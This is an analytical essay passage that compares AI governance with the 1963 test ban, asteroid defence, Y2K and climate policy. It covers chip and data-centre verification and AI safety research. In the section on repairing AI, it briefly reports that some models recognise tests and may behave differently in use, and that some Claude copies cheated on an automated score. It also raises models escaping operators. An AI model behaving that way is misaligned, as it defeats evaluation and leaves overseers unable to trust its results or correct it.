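Both superpowers said that they wanted to end all tests. They ended the ones that each could detect without entering the other's territory.

An explosion in the air can be detected from far away because it sends out sound waves and scatters radioactive particles. American aircraft detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting these particles. An underground explosion mostly produces a tremor, and in 1963 scientists could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. American physicists had also worked out that a bomb set off inside a large cavity would produce a much weaker tremor. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies. By early 1963 the Soviets had offered up to three visits a year, and the Americans had reduced their demand to seven. The negotiators never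 agreed on a number. The final treaty left out underground tests and therefore required no inspectors.

It seems that determined governments could have closed a gap of four inspection visits. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued vigorously, so some powerful people were content with the failure to ban it. Verification determined which tests the treaty covered, but it helped that exempting underground tests suited the weapons laboratories.

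Later experience with nuclear treaties favours strong verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares test bans with treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and treaties that limited American and Soviet arsenals. For each type of treaty, the strongest widely adopted verification system has had no known major failure. For test bans, this system is a network of about 300 sensor stations. Weaker systems did fail, and inspectors repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites when they concentrated on those that governments had declared.

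Without inspections, a country can break a treaty in secret. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union joined the convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspections, and then secretly developed such weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposed system of checks, partly to protect its companies' secrets. AI developers would very likely object for the same reason. Even good inspection rules can stop working when relations worsen. During the war in Ukraine, Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons.

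### What rivals could check for AI

Some parts of AI development are about as visible as an atmospheric test, and others are better hidden than an underground one.

| What a treaty might limit | What a rival could learn from outside | What would need access or informants |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Location and size, from satellite images and power use | What the computers are doing |
| AI chips | Roughly how many exist, since few firms make them | Where each chip is, and whether anyone has altered it |
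| Training runs | Very little | How large a run is and what it is for |
| Research on better training methods | Almost nothing | Most of it |

Miotti relies mainly on what can be seen from outside. The data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from freely available images. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

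If rivals agreed only to limits they could check from outside, as in 1963, they could restrict the building of large data centres but not the use of existing ones. Such a limit would be awkward because the same data centre can train a dangerous new model or answer office workers' questions, whereas nobody depended on atmospheric tests for ordinary work.

MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require much more monitoring inside countries. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, power use, informants and inspections at short notice. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to check whether chips were training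 new models or only running existing ones. Meanwhile, engineers would develop tamper-resistant devices in the chips to do some of this monitoring. To detect research on better AI methods, the proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. These are very large demands by the standards of 1963, when Khrushchev would not accept more than three inspections a year.

It looks less extreme beside what the United States and the Soviet Union later accepted. Baker points out that they eventually told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which is at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. They also accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and all the strongest inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker concludes that checking large-scale AI training could become about as difficult as the checks nuclear states managed.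 For that to happen, engineers would have to find secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and governments would have to set up a limited system early that they could expand quickly.

These conditions are demanding, and Baker treats them with caution. He also thinks states will accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they give AI risks a low priority. Hatz's review adds two technical difficulties. Chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controlling hardware is much less useful once someone has released a trained model's parameters.

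A complete nuclear test ban became easier to check over the decades because scientists got better at distinguishing underground tests from earthquakes. Delay could have the opposite effect on an AI agreement. MIRI and Miotti both expect AI to become harder to monitor, because better methods and more efficient chips would let developers build dangerous systems with less equipment. Progress on inspecting chips could offset some of this, but nobody knows how much.

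### Unequal rivals and the case for pessimism

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that researchers use the comparison to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to identify policies that would probably fail, and to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely, and she argues that critics who list the differences miss this. Her argument is a fair defence of the research, but it gives limited support to the hope that action on AI can repeat a particular past success. She included only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so the 43 are not a fair sample of opinion on whether the comparison holds. The arms-control treaties she gives as examples all came after 1963, and she barely discusses public protest.

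The review's lesson about unequal rivals applies to the United States and China. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that a plan that locks in one country's lead will never look fair to the other. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* raises the same objection to the slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026, because it would preserve America's lead just as China's cheaper and more plentiful electricity was starting to matter. Amodei also wanted tighter export controls, and China's foreign ministry dismissed his essay as fearmongering.

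Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, claims that past arms control succeeded only between equals, and says that Washington now wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. The test ban fits that rule poorly, because in 1963 the United States had about seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. But both countries were vulnerable, since even the smaller Soviet arsenal could destroy American cities. Boudreaux and colleagues likewise trace the non-proliferation treaty to mutual vulnerability, and they doubt that AI agreements will follow until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would be. China may therefore not need to catch up before an agreement is possible, but its leaders and America's would both have to believe that an uncontrolled system could ruin them, whoever built it.

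There are small signs of common ground between the United States and China. In November 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They have since agreed to a dialogue on AI, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) does not count it as arms control, because it includes no verification or enforcement. Neither step has required either country to give up anything it was known to want. Nuclear treaties are also in poor shape. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that anyone can rebuild the old approach among three major nuclear powers. However, it sees more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either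 field.

Martin Wolf, an economics commentator at the *Financial Times*, calls for an AI disarmament treaty between the United States and China but expects the attempt to regulate AI to fail. He makes the case in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a column carried by The Irish Times in June 2026. To explain the main obstacle, he cites Niall Ferguson, who describes two races, one among a few companies and one between the two countries. Washington leaves its companies alone largely because it fears losing to China, so it will not control the race among companies until it has settled the one with China. Wolf adds that AI is advancing extraordinarily fast and has more uses than any other technology.

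The two-race argument rests on a real difference from 1963. Kennedy and Khrushchev controlled their countries' bombs and test sites, and could order the tests stopped. An American president would have to restrain private companies with investors and customers around the world. This makes an agreement harder, but it does not show that one would fail. Governments routinely restrain private companies, and an agreement with China would remove Washington's main reason for not restraining these. Wolf himself thinks that public fear of economic and social disruption might make regulation possible. Fear of fallout helped make the test ban possible, but more than nine years passed between the *Lucky Dragon* and the treaty.

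## The view that an expert programme is enough: asteroids and Y2K

Unlike the ozone treaty and the test ban, the search for asteroids and the repair of computers before 2000 did not require anyone to stop doing something valuable. People who want to deal with AI in the same way ask governments and companies to pay for safety research, test AI systems and strengthen whatever those systems could attack, while developers keep building AI.

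People more often act on this view than argue for it from history. A very clear example is the "superalignment" team that OpenAI created in July 2023 to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, while it continued to develop stronger models.

Some computer security specialists reacted similarly to Anthropic's Mythos model. *Myth and Mythos* (2026), a blog post by the security company FireTail, calls the model a problem of managing software flaws and "not an existential AI crisis". Zach Lewis, who runs information security at a university in St. Louis, was more worried, but in an interview with Fortune (2026) he too recommended familiar work, such as fixing known flaws and limiting what employees' accounts can do. Both were talking about cyberattacks, so neither was claiming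 that repairs would prevent loss of control.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national repair efforts with backing from the United Nations and the World Bank, concluded from Y2K that people can organise across borders to manage the problems their technology creates.

### From a layer of clay to a test in space

The Alvarez team based its 1980 argument for an asteroid impact on a thin layer of clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out. The clay contained far more than the usual amount of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. The team estimated from the amount of iridium that the asteroid had been about 10 kilometres wide. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico. By then astronomers were asking how many large objects still crossed the Earth's path, and nobody had a good answer.

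In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed the Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. Congress then asked NASA to study the problem. The resulting report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), proposed a worldwide network of six telescopes to find most of the large objects within 25 years, but governments did not build the network.

The search for dangerous asteroids gained political support in July 1994, when more than twenty fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. They left dark marks visible through small telescopes, some as wide as the Earth. While the fragments were still falling, a House of Representatives committee asked NASA for a plan to catalogue the largest objects near the Earth. Four years later, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of those at least a kilometre wide. It chose that size because an impact on that scale could disrupt the climate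 of the whole planet. Astronomers reached the goal around 2010, a couple of years late, and no known object of that size has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years.

The next goal has gone much less well. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the objects at least 140 metres across, which could devastate a region, by the end of 2020. By then, astronomers had found about 40%. Many asteroids reflect little sunlight, and telescopes on the ground cannot search the part of the sky close to the Sun. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide came from that direction undetected and exploded about 30 kilometres above the Russian region of Chelyabinsk. The shock wave injured about 1,500 people, most of them through broken glass.

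A space telescope called NEO Surveyor should close much of the gap by detecting the heat that asteroids give off. NASA says it is in integration and testing and will launch no earlier than September 2027. An earlier plan to launch in 2026 slipped, and the formal deadline is now June 2028, according to *Startvorbereitung von NEO Surveyor*. At the earliest, the telescope that astronomers need to meet the 2005 goal will reach space almost seven years after the goal's deadline.

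Engineers have also tested a way to deflect an asteroid. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid and posed no threat to Earth. NASA chose the pair because astronomers could measure the effect from Earth by timing the dips in light as one body passed in front of the other. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. The crash shortened this by about 32 minutes, far more than the mission's minimum target of 73 seconds. Rock thrown off the surface gave Dimorphos a bigger push than the spacecraft did, so an asteroid made of different material might respond differently.

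The warning system was tested in 2025. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile had discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres wide, at the end of December 2024. Their first measurements gave a wide range of possible positions for it on 22 December 2032, and the Earth was inside that range. As new observations narrowed the range, the Earth took up a larger share of it, so the estimated chance of an impact rose, reaching 3.1% on 18 February. Within a week, further observations put the Earth outside the likely path, and the estimate fell almost to zero. The astronomers used the same method throughout, although newspaper readers saw the danger grow and then disappear.

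Asteroids suit an expert programme unusually well. Nobody earns money from them, so no company paid for rival research or lobbied against the search, as CFC makers did. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, and observing the asteroid does not change its path. NASA could also test deflection on a harmless asteroid. AI developers, by contrast, profit from the systems that worry people, and they cannot calculate what a new model will do. They can test control methods on weaker models, but a method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one.

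The programme has also had an easier task than its reputation suggests. So far astronomers have mainly found that the largest objects pose no danger for now, and no government has had to deflect an asteroid on course to hit Earth. If one did, other governments might well object, because a push that fell short could move the point of impact from one country to another. Congress and NASA also missed the deadline for the 140-metre goal by many years even though nobody opposed the search, which suggests that a programme without opponents can still lack people who insist on funding it.

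### Repairing the date fault

Y2K shows what experts can do with a real deadline. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) explains the fault using the example of a person born in 1950. In 1999, a computer that stored years as two digits would subtract 50 from 99 and correctly get an age of 49. In 2000, it would subtract 50 from 00 and get minus 50. One program might ignore the error, another might fill a database with wrong ages, and a third might stop working. It was almost impossible to predict which would happen.

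Martyn Thomas, who led the accounting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work for several years, describes several related faults in his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017). The clocks in some personal computers could not pass from 1999 to 2000 correctly, and one common type would jump back to 1994. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the end of a file. Others had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year. Factories and buildings also relied on small controllers with their own clocks, and often nobody had documented the controllers' software.

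Engineers had a great advantage with the Y2K fault, because they could test for it by setting a clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in mid-1997, the security system stopped letting anyone in or out, and the machines that recorded working hours failed too. The food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers. Only about 83 used dates, and about three of those (4%) had a problem with the year 2000. These tests suggest that faults in machinery were rare but that a single one could shut a plant.

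Warnings also worked in practice. At the end of 1996 a leap-year error shut down an aluminium plant and damaged its equipment. Operators at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard the news in time to override the system by hand, according to Thomas.

Much of the pressure to make repairs came from auditors and lawyers. By 1997 most audit firms had written to their clients asking for proof that essential systems would work in 2000. Without it, the auditors might not be able to approve the company's accounts. This gave directors who had left the matter to technicians a reason to take it up themselves. American companies also risked lawsuits if their systems broke down and harmed customers.

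Governments added to this pressure but left most of the work to the owners of the computers. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem wrote in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that there was too little time for top-down regulation, except in industries that already had strong regulators. In February 1998, President Clinton set up a council led by John Koskinen. In each of its more than twenty working groups, a federal agency brought together an industry's trade associations.

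Companies had been reluctant to tell one another what they knew, because a mistaken statement could bring a lawsuit and sharing information could look like collusion. A US law of October 1998 limited their liability for statements about Y2K made in good faith and eased the worry about collusion. Another, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged companies to settle problems before going to court. The Securities and Exchange Commission reminded listed companies that the rules against fraud covered what they told investors about Y2K, and took action against brokers that failed to report how ready they were.

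Other countries joined late. About 120 sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen later said that probably half the delegates were not sure why they were there. More than 170 countries took part in the next meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had started a serious national effort.

The Y2K repair therefore took more than funding experts. Owners had to pay for repairs, and auditors, courts and regulators could make trouble for those who did nothing. Still, owners kept the use of their computers and often ended up with better ones. The International Y2K Cooperation Center attributes much of the cooperation between countries to a shared threat with a fixed date. Australia's Treasury had noticed beforehand that knowing the exact timing let firms plan how to keep producing until someone fixed the fault, as The Canberra Times recounts in *Treasury's call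 for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

Some systems did fail. In the United States, the public health insurer Medicare paid some bills late, a few card companies charged customers twice, several places had trouble with emergency calls, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a time. The Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage, and a nuclear power plant abroad had faults that did not affect safety. The Senate Special Committee counted hundreds of reported problems but no serious disruption. It also noted that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

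### Whether the repair was necessary

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 1999 that most Y2K work was unnecessary, and he made the case again in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005). There he accepts that a few systems had to run without interruption and deserved thorough repair. For everything else he recommends "fix on failure", which means repairing something only after it breaks, as organisations do with most software faults.

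His best evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy was widely considered the least prepared of the rich countries, and its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. Much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. American and Australian officials warned travellers about such countries and prepared to withdraw embassy staff, but little went wrong there. Many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries also did nothing and reopened in January without trouble.

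Quiggin also thinks that people could have predicted this. The consultancy Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, he reasons, the best forecast for 2000 was also no critical failures, even if all repairs had stopped. This is a fair argument for winding down the effort in 1999, but a weaker one against the repairs of earlier years, which may be why no critical failures were reported in 1999.

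The officials who ran the effort have an answer to the Italian example. According to the Senate Special Committee, observers underestimated how much work the late countries did in the last two months of 1999. Multinational companies had also repaired their foreign offices and pushed their host countries to prepare, and some organisations postponed the problem by setting their clocks back. Late starters also had more accurate automated tools, which the International Y2K Cooperation Center estimates cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents. By 1999 engineers knew which kinds of equipment rarely had a date problem, so nobody had to check them all again.

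Quiggin replies that if Italy could wait and then use other countries' results, Australia could have done the same. But someone had to build the tools and run the first tests, and the countries that went first were mostly those that depended most on computers and faced the greatest risk from waiting. His point is stronger against the later, broader work, in which organisations checked fax machines and microwave ovens. By late 1999, tests suggested that about 0.001% of chips inside equipment would fail, whereas forecasters a year earlier had expected 2 to 3%.

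Twenty-five years later, Quiggin found in *Y2K* that almost nobody had changed their mind. Several people who had worked on the repairs objected in the comments. One, a former software engineer for medical laboratories, said his team had found faults that would have affected companies testing samples for millions of patients. A failure there would have been hard to fix afterwards, because samples perish and urgent tests cannot wait. Quiggin agreed that such systems needed repair, so the remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. It concerns how many critical systems there were and how much checking it took to find them.

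An early evaluation might have settled this, but Quiggin notes that neither Australia nor the United States carried out a serious one. Evidence was also being lost, because companies had no reason to publicise faults they had already fixed. In surveys before 2000, more than 70% of companies said they had experienced Y2K failures, but the public had heard about almost none of them.

The uneventful New Year could not show whether the repairs had worked or there had been little to repair, because people would have expected the same result either way. The columnist Keith Rankin noted on 6 January 2000 that some people were already calling the scare a conspiracy by computer consultants (Rankin, 2000, *Rankin On Thursday*). A critic quoted in the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* compared the officials to a man selling tiger repellent on a London high street, who points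 out that no customer has been hurt by a tiger. The comparison is unfair to the engineers who had watched systems fail in tests, but most people had never heard of those tests. Asteroid searchers have less of this problem because they can publish the orbit of each object they rule out.

Quiggin gives a good account of why hardly anyone inside large organisations resisted the spending. A manager who argued against repairs would get little credit if nothing happened and a great deal of blame if something did, while nobody was sued for repairing too much. This probably led to waste, but it also helps explain why organisations acted on time. Phillimore and Davison (2002) observe in *A precautionary tale* that companies and governments which routinely opposed precaution on global warming championed it for Y2K. One likely reason is that a company that failed to repair its computers would have been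 the first to suffer, whereas most of the harm from its carbon dioxide falls on other people.

Y2K also fits the five conditions imperfectly. Owners considered the remedy worth paying for, and industry had plenty to sell. But there was no scientific agreement in the usual sense, because, as Quiggin points out, there was almost no peer-reviewed research on how serious the fault was. Nor were there few producers, since millions of organisations had to act. Those two conditions seem unnecessary when each owner can protect itself.

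### Repairing the software that AI can attack

The closest match to Y2K in today's AI debate is the need to fix flaws in ordinary software. AI models have become very good at finding flaws in code, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades. Attackers can use these flaws to break into computers unless the owners learn of them first and fix them. The technologist Anil Dash compares this with the 1990s, when organisations everywhere had to update their systems at once (Dash, 2026, *Y2K 2.0*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects a "patch wave", a large number of urgent updates to software of every kind, according to eWeek's *‘Patch Wave’ Warning* (2026).

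Anthropic has already let Google, Microsoft, Apple and others try its new model, Mythos, on their own products before wider release. Mozilla used an early version to examine the code of its Firefox browser, and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. This is good evidence for the expert view, since the same ability that makes the model dangerous also helped to remove some of the danger, and people could keep using their browsers.

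But Dash thinks the task is harder than Y2K because nobody knows which systems are faulty or "what date the new millennium starts". Programmers in 1998 were looking for one kind of mistake, while software maintainers now have to deal with many kinds, and a model released next year may find flaws that this year's models missed. Much of the world's shared code also depends on volunteers, who are already struggling with a mass of poor code written by AI, and millions of devices will never receive an update.

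Y2K also involved no attackers. Attackers search for computers that their owners have neglected, and they can study an update to learn which flaw it repairs, then target owners who have not yet installed it. "Fix on failure" would have worked for most systems in 2000 because people could see that something had broken. It is weaker against an intruder, who may stay hidden for months before doing any damage. FireTail concedes in its own post that an owner who needs months to test and install an update has no defence against a program that can scan their systems in seconds.

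The repairs would still reduce the harm from misuse, and more secure networks would give an AI system that had escaped its operators fewer places to go. But the repairs would not change what the system was trying to do.

### Repairing AI itself

Safety researchers who want to fix AI models have no single known fault to look for, as Y2K programmers had with the two-digit year. They disagree about which faults matter most and how anyone would know that a model no longer had them. Chrysler could learn what would happen in 2000 by changing the date on its plant's computers, because the computers could not tell a test from the real thing. Some AI models can recognise that they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use.

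AI safety researchers also work on systems that keep changing. Every Y2K repair reduced the number of faulty systems, and few programmers were still adding new ones by 1999. AI developers replace their models every few months, and each new model may have abilities and faults that the last one lacked. Safety work can speed up these changes. For example, methods for getting models to follow instructions were developed partly as safety research, and they made the models far more useful to customers.

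What happened to OpenAI's superalignment team shows how much the Y2K effort depended on its fixed date. OpenAI had set the team's deadline itself, and could abandon it without any computer failing or any auditor refusing to sign its accounts. It dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when the team's two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He continued the work at Anthropic, so the research did not stop.

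The best reply is that AI may soon do much of the safety research itself. That research could then speed up along with the models and keep pace without a slowdown in development. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which nine copies of its Claude model worked on how a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the performance gap between the two models was closed under this supervision. Human researchers had closed about a quarter of the gap in a week, and the Claude copies closed nearly all of it within days.

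The result is impressive, but the problem was convenient because a computer could score each attempt automatically. That is rarely possible when the question is whether a powerful model is safe. Some of the copies found ways to cheat on the score, and the researchers had to catch them. When Anthropic tried the most successful method on one of its larger commercial models, it saw no clear improvement. The experiment supports the claim that AI can speed up safety research where people can check the answers. It gives much less support to the idea that AI could take over the parts people cannot check. The same kind of automation can also speed up the development of stronger models, so safety research would have to gain more from it than development does.

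AI developers already correct many faults after release, and this "fix on failure" approach is often reasonable for a chatbot that gives wrong answers. Quiggin makes an exception to this approach for critical systems that cannot be allowed to stop. The exception would also cover any model that could escape its operators, because they might then be unable to repair it. Someone would have to identify those models before they failed and keep developers from running them until they were repaired. The expert programme would then have to be combined with restraint, at least for the most dangerous models.

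Loeb takes a different lesson from Y2K. He is more interested in how companies are building AI into banking, telecommunications and energy to save money than in whether it will end the world. Programmers once dropped the first two digits of the year for the same reason, and official standards helped spread the habit. The computer scientist Robert Bemer warned about it in 1971, when it would have been fairly cheap to change. Organisations waited until the late 1990s, by which time people who had never touched a computer depended on the programs. Experts could keep a list of where AI is in use and maintain a way to run essential services without it. This would be modest work and would not require anyone to agree about superintelligence.

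## The view that AI will repeat the delay on climate change

People who expect AI to repeat the delay on climate change think AI is more like coal than like the year 2000 computer bug. Owners fixed the bug to protect themselves, but most of the damage from burning coal falls on other people. Those who hold this view argue that when a hazard comes from something the whole economy wants, warnings lead to panels, summits and promises long before they lead to cuts.

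People who hold this view see AI as already at the stage of promises. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) counts more than 60 countries with national AI strategies and hundreds of companies with voluntary safety commitments. It compares this with climate policy before 2005, when the European Union began to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* gives three reasons why rules lag behind: private companies control the research as well as the products, most states fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, and governments handle collective action problems badly, as climate change shows.

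In *Governing the unprecedented*, Josephine Schwab argues that people working on AI are ignoring what climate negotiators learned about scientific uncertainty, uneven harm and the temptation to free-ride on others' efforts. Climate change became politically unavoidable only once the harm was visible. She thinks waiting that long would be worse with AI, because there may be only a matter of years in which to take precautions. She therefore wants governments to license powerful models before release.

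In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who works on climate accepted many of the parallels but said they mostly showed how hard coordination is and gave little idea of how to do better. Schwab agreed that her essay was mainly a diagnosis, but suggested that governments could make specific test results a legal condition of release, a treaty could make leaving expensive, and campaigners could work through groups that already have access to parliaments. She conceded that setting such tests has been difficult while AI changes so quickly. Of her suggestions, making it expensive to leave a treaty has the most support from the climate record.

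### From Keeling's measurements to 2026

In March 1958 the American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring atmospheric carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, and within a few years his measurements showed it rising steadily. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, most likely by about 3°C. Later research has narrowed that range but barely changed the central estimate, so governments had a roughly correct figure six years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

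In June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the warming was real. That year, two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research for governments, and a conference in Toronto proposed cutting the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that emissions had instead risen by 32% by 2004. It adds that Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg had each promised to meet the target for their own emissions, and all of them missed it.

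| Year | Step | Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Keeling's record begins | 315 |
| 1979 | Charney report | 337 |
| 1988 | Hansen's testimony; founding of the IPCC | 352 |
| 1992 | Framework convention on climate change | 356 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 364 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 401 |
| 2026 | UN conference fails to adopt its main agreement | 428 |

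The 1992 UN climate convention set a non-binding goal for richer countries to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000. In Kyoto those countries accepted cuts that averaged about 5%, while China, India and other developing countries accepted none. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, under which each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has left that agreement twice.

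The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in fossil emissions for the year, partly because the conflict with Iran reduced oil use. Peat fires and forest damage more than offset this, so total emissions rose from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. Greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to bring warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century, according to UN estimates in dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). Governments' planned measures would cut them by 15% at most.

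The annual UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended in November 2026 without its main agreement. Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* reports that the European Union and others rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels, while Saudi Arabia and other oil states opposed naming them. Any one of nearly 200 countries can block a decision. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that delegates still agreed on 36 other agenda items, including rules for a work programme on climate funding. People who are pessimistic about AI fear much the same result, in which institutions stay busy but reach no agreement on the activity that causes the harm.

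### Why the United States paid for ozone and refused Kyoto

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although all would gain if all contributed. A binding treaty can solve such a problem. Sunstein argues that neither the Montreal Protocol nor the Kyoto Protocol solved a prisoner's dilemma for the United States, because the country stood to gain from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals even if it acted alone and, by influential estimates, to lose from Kyoto even if every party complied. Sunstein thinks a better climate treaty, with developing countries included and worldwide trading of permits, would benefit the world as a whole.

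The Senate's votes fit his account. It approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in 1988. In July 1997, months before negotiators finished the Kyoto text, it voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Britain did roughly the reverse. Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that it was reluctant to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but actively supported limits on greenhouse gases. Separate calculations for each treaty can explain why the two countries swapped sides, which a country's general attitude to the environment cannot easily do.

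Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objects that cost-benefit analysis can't be meaningfully applied to climate change, and that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. The second objection fits Sunstein's argument fairly well, because the range of activities helps explain why Kyoto looked so expensive. As to the first, Sunstein's argument requires only that politicians acted on the cost-benefit estimates, whether or not the estimates were meaningful.

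Whether a government thinks restraint on AI is worthwhile depends heavily on whether it believes it could control the system. A government that doesn't believe this has a reason to stop even if others continue, as the United States had with CFCs. A government that believes it could keep control will see restraint much as the US Senate saw the Kyoto Protocol, as a large sacrifice for a small gain.

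Barrett emphasizes enforcement more than Sunstein does. He argues that a climate treaty must attract countries, make them comply and require large cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. The United States stayed out, partly because it feared that heavy industry would move to countries without limits. Russia joined with a limit well above its actual emissions, which gave it spare permits to sell. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target, and it later left without penalty.

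Barrett contrasts this with world trade rules. When the United States imposed illegal tariffs on steel, the European Union prepared to tax American goods in return, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Barrett doubts that trade penalties would work as well for the whole climate problem, because officials would struggle to calculate how much carbon went into each product. He prefers separate agreements for particular gases and industries, and still recommends linking them to trade (Barrett, 2024).

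AI shares climate change's free-rider problem. But the proposed limits on trade in AI chips would cover a much narrower class of goods than limits on everything made with fossil fuels would, so in this respect AI seems more like CFCs than coal.

Uncertainty about how much pollution would cause a catastrophe makes free riding worse, according to Barrett's later work, which Florian Jehn summarises in a blog post on the ozone treaty. If countries knew the exact limit, they could divide up the safe amount, and each would have a strong reason to keep to its share. If the limit could lie anywhere in a wide range, each country is tempted to assume that it lies at the top, and together they may exceed it.

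Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be to escape human control, so the same temptation applies to AI developers. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog post written around 2023, concludes that any numerical limit on AI would be arbitrary, like the 1.5°C and 2°C targets. An arbitrary limit can still be useful, but people may forget that it is arbitrary. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, says that many people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge. When warming passed that level in 2024, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost.

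### The other causes of delay

Billions of people emit carbon dioxide, so no small group could end emissions by agreement. AI does not have this problem at the moment. The climate campaigner counts a handful of leading laboratories and one or two dozen states that matter, and thinks AI might therefore be easier to address.

Lobbying is a closer match. Jehn points out that CFC makers sold many other chemicals, whereas fossil fuel companies sell little else. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies, among others, formed the Global Climate Coalition, which disputed the science and campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol. Even under the Montreal Protocol, a fairly small lobby caused years of delay. American farmers used methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that destroys ozone, to sterilise soil for crops such as strawberries. They won exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption",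 although the gas turned out to be relatively easy to replace.

Many people in the AI industry admit that their product could be dangerous, which the fossil fuel industry long refused to do. This offers limited reassurance, because large oil companies have accepted the basic science of warming for years and still drill for oil.

Governments also have to pay for emission cuts long before most of the benefit arrives. Bagenstose (2022), in *Humanity healed the ozone hole*, quotes the ozone chemist Susan Solomon as saying that people are good at fighting "hot crises" but bad at slow, serious problems. If the worst dangers from AI are only a few years away, leaders who refuse to act could suffer the consequences themselves. That gives them more reason to act than they had on climate, provided they believe the forecast. They would still find it hard to show voters what they had achieved, because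 preventing a disaster leaves nothing as visible as a new wind farm. Restraint on AI might also delay medical advances, which nobody expected from burning less coal.

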